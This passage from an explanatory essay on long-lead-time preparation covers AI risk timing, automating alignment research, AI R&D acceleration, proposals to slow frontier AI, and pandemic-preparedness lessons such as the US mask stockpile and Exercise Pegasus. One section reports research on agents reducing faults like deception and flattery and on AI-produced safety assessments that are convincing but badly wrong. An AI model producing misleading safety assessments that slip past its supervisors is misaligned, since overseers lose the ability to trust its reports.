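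This model assumes that work done today does not attract more work. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that both fields grow exponentially and that any boost today lasts. The result depends on the probabilities and on how much work people have already done on each problem. With a median ratio of 3 for past work, the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later danger about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

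These numbers are too uncertain to set a budget by. The first model gives 0.12 if every input takes the lowest estimate that a colleague gave, and 153 if every input takes the highest. The useful finding is that a less likely danger can deserve more attention if it would arrive while few people were working on it. This advantage shrinks as more people enter the field. If later researchers would do only three times as much work, rather than ten times as much, the first model would give 0.99, and work on either problem would be about equally valuable.

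That may already have happened among specialists. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for the possibility that world-transforming AI arrives early, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on that. His range for its arrival runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until events are under way.

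Projects with long lead times can still make sense. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and gives a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. If that chance were one in two, the book would keep only half, but it could still be worth writing if it were several times better than the alternatives.

### Leaving the work to future AI

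If AI will soon do research faster and better than people, much of what people do by hand now may be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand is useful only until then. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later, although they want a few people to develop expertise in it.

They argue that other problems cannot wait for *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Some will arrive before it does. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control the stronger AI that could have helped to remove them. Others need slow human steps. Better AI may not speed up a treaty negotiation much, and leaders often hold office for years.

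Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. They could agree now to share, but once one of them had won, the winner would have little reason to do so.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend work that would let people use AI sooner. Researchers can gather data and define questions for AI to work on, and governments can change the purchasing and secrecy rules that keep officials from using the best models. These preparations require fairly few resources and could help with problems that nobody has listed.

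#### Can AI do the alignment research?

MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly consider what to leave to an AI that people have already aligned. A more ambitious plan is to leave much of alignment research to AI too. Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of working but could fail in many ways (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025).

The best evidence for the plan comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked to reduce known faults, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The agents' best methods could outperform ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. However, each person had at most eight hours to develop a single idea, while the agents could keep improving theirs against the tests. Researchers also already knew how to measure these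 faults.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), explain why success there may not carry over. Much alignment research consists of tasks without a clear test of success, such as judging whether several pieces of evidence together show that a model is safe. An AI could make systematic mistakes on such tasks without intending to deceive, and its supervisors might not notice. A safety assessment could then be convincing but badly wrong, and lead a company to release a dangerous model.

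Asking more AI systems to check the assessment would add little if they shared the same blind spot. People therefore have to work out how to judge this research before they depend on it. That work takes a long time, so it makes little sense to leave it until later.

### How much research AI already does

Even trustworthy help from AI could arrive too late if AI speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities before it can do the hardest safety work. Evidence from late 2026 suggests this is a serious possibility.

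The strongest evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and examined Anthropic's research from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its conclusions. METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

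Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. The company has said it may soon reach that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, and calculates that, by simple extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

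Other tests show how uneven AI's abilities are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs models. OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

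In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best result achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

These findings are compatible, because METR studied people and AI working together, while Owen and Bye tested AI alone. A company can double its pace with agents that run experiments well but seldom have an important new idea. Agents do best when a program can score the result, which is possible for much research on AI capabilities but not for judging a safety argument. If that difference lasts, the warning time for new dangers will shrink before AI can do much to shorten the lead time of the safety work that needs the most judgement.

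### Slowing development to gain time

Governments and companies can shorten a preparation's lead time, or they can lengthen the warning time by slowing AI development. "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement mentioned at the start, is about the second approach. It appeared on July 28, 2026, and Willison (2026) lists the chief scientist of OpenAI and the head of Anthropic among the signers.

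In an open letter, employees at frontier AI labs asked the US government to support work on the tools for a slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026) points out that they did not ask for a slowdown now. Their request follows the lead-time rule, since a government that waited for an emergency before working out how to verify a slowdown would probably be too late.

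*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September, calling for companies to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation, including independent evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a new leading model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on the next one.

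Anthropic has promised a 14-day version as an experiment. It is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

#### Would the wait be long enough?

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a computer model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock doubt that these waits would provide that much time. Their figures depend on one model's assumptions, but their explanation for the small effect is convincing.

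A modest slowdown helps most with preparations that are nearly ready. For the government with six months' warning, an extra 126 days would extend the warning to about ten months at best. This would protect the misuse rule against a nasty surprise, but a corps of evaluators it began hiring at the first sign would still be more than two years late.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the danger very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, Lifland would have American companies resume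 as slowly as they could without falling behind.

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. The disagreement is partly about how long the remaining safety work will take. A series of short delays might help a lot if the work needs two years, but would hardly help if it needs ten.

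#### Competition and stored-up progress

A company that waits alone may lose ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A wait required by law would solve this among American companies, but not between countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such rules would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they could favour the countries that ignored them.

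Slowing one part of development can also let progress build up in another. If companies stopped training but kept finding better methods, they could make a sudden jump when training resumed, and people would have less warning when they needed it most. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting rapid AI progress earlier might spread it over a longer period, because there would be less room for quick improvement. That is a risky way to gain time, because the first dangers would also arrive earlier, when fewer preparations are ready.

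annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, tries to avoid the jump by letting training continue. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, and could use that version only for safety tests until a fixed period had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults take longer to find in more capable models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to fight a harmful model that was already causing damage.

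## Keeping preparations usable and checking that they work

The case for starting slow work early leaves out upkeep. Whatever people build has to stay usable until they need it, which may be ten years later.

For example, if 15% of a trained team leaves each year and nobody replaces them, 44% of the team remains after five years (0.85⁵). In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, one member said that local emergency planners lacked the money to keep staff they had just trained for a pandemic.

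Budgets also fall when nothing happens. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated in 2009 that each dollar the US government spent on preparing for disasters prevented about $15 of later damage. Yet voters rewarded the president's party only for relief after a disaster, so politicians had little to gain from paying for preparation.

### The masks that nobody replaced

The United States keeps emergency medical supplies in its Strategic National Stockpile. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, officials sent out 85 million close-fitting masks called N95 respirators. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* reports that manufacturers called for immediate restocking that year, and an association of state health officials did the same in 2010.

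In March 2020, the stockpile had about 12 million usable N95s, another 5 million that had expired, and 30 million surgical masks. Together, the usable masks came to about 1% of the 3.5 billion the country would need in a severe pandemic.

The managers did not restock masks because they spent their budget of about $600 million a year mainly on drugs and antidotes that hospitals could not easily buy elsewhere. Masks were normally easy to buy, but in a pandemic every hospital wants them at the same time, and most American hospitals kept only enough for immediate use. Much of the supply also came from abroad. In August 2019, a four-day national exercise, Crimson Contagion, showed that foreign governments would probably keep masks for their own citizens. Officials circulated the findings in January 2020, the month of the first American covid-19 cases.

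Restocking would have been fairly cheap. If a mask costs $1 and lasts five years, keeping 85 million in stock costs $17 million a year, or about 3% of the stockpile's budget. Those masks would have been only 2.4% of the 3.5 billion masks, so they would have given factories time to increase production but not ended the shortage. HHS's *Building a More Resilient Strategic National Stockpile* puts the department's later emergency investment in protective equipment, ventilators and medicines at $8.8 billion.

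The system for deciding what to buy had also deteriorated. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, found that the stockpile's budget fell overall between 2010 and 2017 while its duties grew. The committee that advised on purchases did not meet from 2018 to 2020, so managers were relying on a review of the stockpile's 2016 contents. The auditors also found that staff distributed supplies well, sending out about 90% of the relevant stock by late March 2020, but there was too little of it.

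Australia had a similar problem. Its reserve fell from 40 million masks in 2009 to 12 million in January 2020, according to *At the Epicenter of COVID-19*.

### The cancelled mRNA projects

The stockpile shrank through neglect, but governments also end preparations on purpose. On August 5, 2025, HHS (2025) announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and that BARDA, its agency for developing emergency medicines, would start no new ones. In May, HHS had revoked Moderna's contract, worth nearly $600 million, to develop a bird flu vaccine (The Cancer Letter, *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*).

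The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as covid-19 and influenza, and that the department would move the money to other vaccines. Trial results contradict his claim about protection. Both mRNA vaccines of 2020 worked very well against covid-19 in their main trials. Their protection against infection faded over time and was weaker against new variants, but protection against severe illness lasted longer. For influenza, Reason's *RFK Jr. Shifts $500 Million From mRNA Research to Safer Vaccines* (2025) cites a Moderna trial in which people given an mRNA vaccine had 26.6% fewer cases than people given a standard one.

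Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, gave a different reason, that too many people distrusted the technology for it to remain viable. An immunologist quoted anonymously in Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* replied that Kennedy had fed this distrust by misrepresenting the vaccines. Public distrust matters because a vaccine protects fewer people if many refuse it. This is a good reason to develop alternatives alongside mRNA, but a weak reason to abandon the fastest method available.

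Rick Bright, a former head of BARDA, told reporters that the decision to cancel $500 million in mRNA vaccine research projects undermined the ability to respond quickly to new biological threats, according to HealthDay's *RFK Jr. Cancels $500M in mRNA Vaccine Research Projects*. A later government could restore the money in a single budget, but reassembling the research teams would take longer.

### A promise that became expensive

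A promise can also weaken over time. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. The company also argued that it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had become less willing to regulate, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and safety goals. It would consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

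Chris Painter of METR, the testing organisation, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind AI capabilities, and worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. In November 2026, more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, cited the February decision.

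Anthropic reasonably argues that a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But it already had competitors in 2023, when a pause seemed remote. The bigger change was that by 2026 a pause seemed much closer. Such a promise is easy to keep until its condition is nearly met, which is when other people most need to rely on it. Officials who rely on a company's promise to address a danger should therefore ask what the company would lose by keeping it when it applies. The voluntary promises in the 2026 accords have the same weakness.

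Some promises are easier to keep because they are smaller. Anthropic's wait before using a new model in its own research lasts 14 days, whereas an open-ended pause could put the company out of business. A company could also promise to pause only if its rivals do, which is a weaker commitment but might last longer.

### When success looks like a false alarm

When preparation prevents a problem, it may leave no visible result. A well-known example is the work programmers did before the year 2000 to fix date errors. Older programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or reject a delivery.

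The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the year 2000 computer problem between 1995 and 2001. Worldwide estimates ran from $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. One of the more serious failures came to light months later in Sheffield, where a hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and given more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

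Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less by most accounts, and they also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin took this as evidence that much of the money was wasted. He also pointed to small businesses and schools in rich countries that had done almost nothing and suffered little. He thought waiting and fixing whatever broke would have been cheaper for most systems.

The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks, because Russia relied less on computers and countries that started late could use corrected software that American companies had already paid to develop. The comparison with small businesses is better, but they mostly used recent office computers, while the oldest and most complicated programs were in banks, insurers and government departments. Nearly all of those organisations made repairs, so nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. Martyn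 Thomas, who led international work on the problem at the consultancy Deloitte, has insisted that engineers found and corrected many serious faults.

Both sides can be right about different systems. Suppose checking a system costs £2,000 and there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious fault. If a failure would cost an office £10,000, the expected loss is £500 and it is cheaper to wait. If a failure would cost a hospital £1 million, the expected loss is £50,000 and it is cheaper to check. The repairs to critical systems were probably justified, but some of the checking elsewhere probably wasn't.

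Engineers could collect better evidence by copying an unrepaired system, setting its clock forward to January 2000 and recording what failed. If more organisations had published such results, the dispute would be easier to settle. People who prepare for other dangers can also keep a record of what failed in tests before they fixed it.

### Scores on paper

If a quiet year is little evidence of readiness, planners need another way to measure it before a crisis. One approach is to score countries on their laws, plans and facilities.

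In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers used mainly public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, then combined the answers into a score out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th with 54.

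Within two years, the United States and Britain had recorded far more covid-19 deaths per person than New Zealand. Several early studies found that countries with higher scores had no fewer recorded deaths than others, and some found that they had more.

Recorded deaths are a poor basis for the comparison, however. Countries with few tests and incomplete death records miss many covid-19 deaths, and countries with older populations lose more people to the same virus. Researchers can reduce the problem of missed deaths by using *excess deaths*, which are deaths from all causes above the number normally expected. To adjust for age, they can divide a country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the same rate as in a reference country.

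Suppose two countries have a million people each, and in one of them, the reference country, covid-19 killed 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Recorded covid-19 deaths | 1,800 | 400 |
| Excess deaths | 1,920 | 1,170 |
| Deaths expected from its ages | 2,400 | 975 |
| Excess deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.8 | 1.2 |

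Going by recorded deaths, the older country did 4.5 times worse. After both corrections, it did better.

In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues made corrections of this kind and found that countries with higher scores on the index had lower death rates, even after allowing for income. Several members of the team had helped to produce the index. They found this link using estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, but not using those from the World Health Organization or The Economist. The estimates differ because researchers have to estimate unrecorded deaths in countries with poor records.

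A 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries also adjusted for age, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. It is therefore still unclear how well the index predicts pandemic deaths, though the early finding that countries with higher scores did worse was probably misleading.

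Part of the difficulty is that the overall score is an average. The United States ranked 175th for access to health care and received the lowest possible score for public confidence in government, but still came first overall because it scored so well in other areas. Planners would learn more from a country's lowest scores than from its overall score, because excellent laboratories cannot make up for patients who avoid the doctor because of the cost during an epidemic.

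The index also could not measure whether leaders would use their preparations. A government with a good plan gets full marks for it even if ministers abandon it once a pandemic is under way, as British ministers did in March 2020.

### What an exercise can reveal

An exercise tests whether people can use a plan. In the autumn of 2025, Britain held Exercise Pegasus, its largest ever pandemic simulation. UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) describes three main days, September 18, October 9 and October 30, which covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a disease. The disease was caused by a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), officials deliberately chose a scenario unlike earlier pandemics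 and had to respond without immediate access to vaccines or treatments.

Every government department took part, and around 6,000 professionals joined in each phase. The UK government has published some early findings:

- Local organisations in particular needed clearer guidance on who would make which decisions.
- Advice on preventing infection was not clear enough, especially for care homes and other social care.
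- Health and care employers had gaps in their ability to fit-test respirators, which means checking that a mask seals against the wearer's face.
- Scientists needed to be able to develop diagnostic tests for more families of germs.
- Departments needed to decide who would get tests and protective equipment first when supplies were short.

The fit-testing gap is the kind of fault that a paper score can easily miss, because a warehouse full of respirators looks like readiness.

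Exercises leave some things untested. Marsh (2025), in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, told the board of NHS England that the exercise would test only selected parts of the country's arrangements. In the Lords debate, another member objected that it took place on separate days with breaks between them, while a real pandemic wears people down for months. Pegasus could show whether officials knew whom to call, but not whether they could keep working at that pace for so long. *What Joint Exercises Assume About How Crises Behave*, published in October 2026 by RUSI, a British defence institute, makes a related criticism of military exercises. Their organisers tend to assume that a crisis will come alone, be easy to recognise and end on schedule.

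Officials also have to fix the faults that an exercise finds. After Exercise Cygnus, Britain's large influenza exercise of 2016, officials concluded that the country's preparations were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. *Annex B*, the UK government's report on the exercise, contains 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, officials had completed work on only eight, partly because the government had moved staff to planning for leaving the European Union without a deal.

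It is too early to say whether Pegasus will have more effect. The organisers planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026, and the government has promised a full report this winter. Officials are due to review their pandemic strategy in 2028, and the number of faults they have fixed by then will be a better measure of readiness than the number they found.

Scores and exercises are most useful together. Scoring 195 countries costs much less than running 195 national exercises, and the scores can show which plans or facilities are missing. Exercises can then test the ones that exist.

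### A checklist

Anyone responsible for a preparation can ask six questions about it.

1. *Do people use it between emergencies?* The British health department is starting to pass stockpiled protective equipment through ordinary hospital use and replace it as it goes, so that less of it expires. REMAP-CAP stayed ready in a similar way, by testing treatments for everyday pneumonia.
2. *Does one named person or body own it?* HHS moved the American stockpile to a different agency in 2018 without a plan for integrating it. When covid-19 arrived, staff were still switching between two computer systems and had to explain to their new colleagues how the stockpile worked. On March 19, 2020, the White House put another agency in charge of the whole response, which disrupted communication with the states.
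3. *Is the money protected, including money for upkeep?* In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks, which gave manufacturers a reason to develop them. But the stockpile had to store and later replace these products from its ordinary budget, so each purchase left less for everything else.
4. *Do people practise regularly, with someone responsible for fixing what goes wrong?* Nearly a decade passed between Cygnus and Pegasus. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, as Scottish Government (2026) records. Ministers have promised one major national exercise a year, though not always on a pandemic.
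5. *Does it have an expiry date?* This applies to plans as well as masks. Britain's influenza strategy of 2011 was just over eight years old when covid-19 appeared, and the government did not replace it until March 2026. If the strategy had lapsed after five years, officials would have had to examine its assumptions in 2016.
6. *Is there a rule for stopping?* The World Health Organization required two years of searching without a case before it would accept that a region was free of smallpox. The last natural case occurred in 1977, experts certified the end of the disease in 1979, and countries could then give up routine vaccination, which occasionally caused serious harm. If HHS had set a standard of protection in advance for its mRNA projects, everyone could have checked whether they had failed it.
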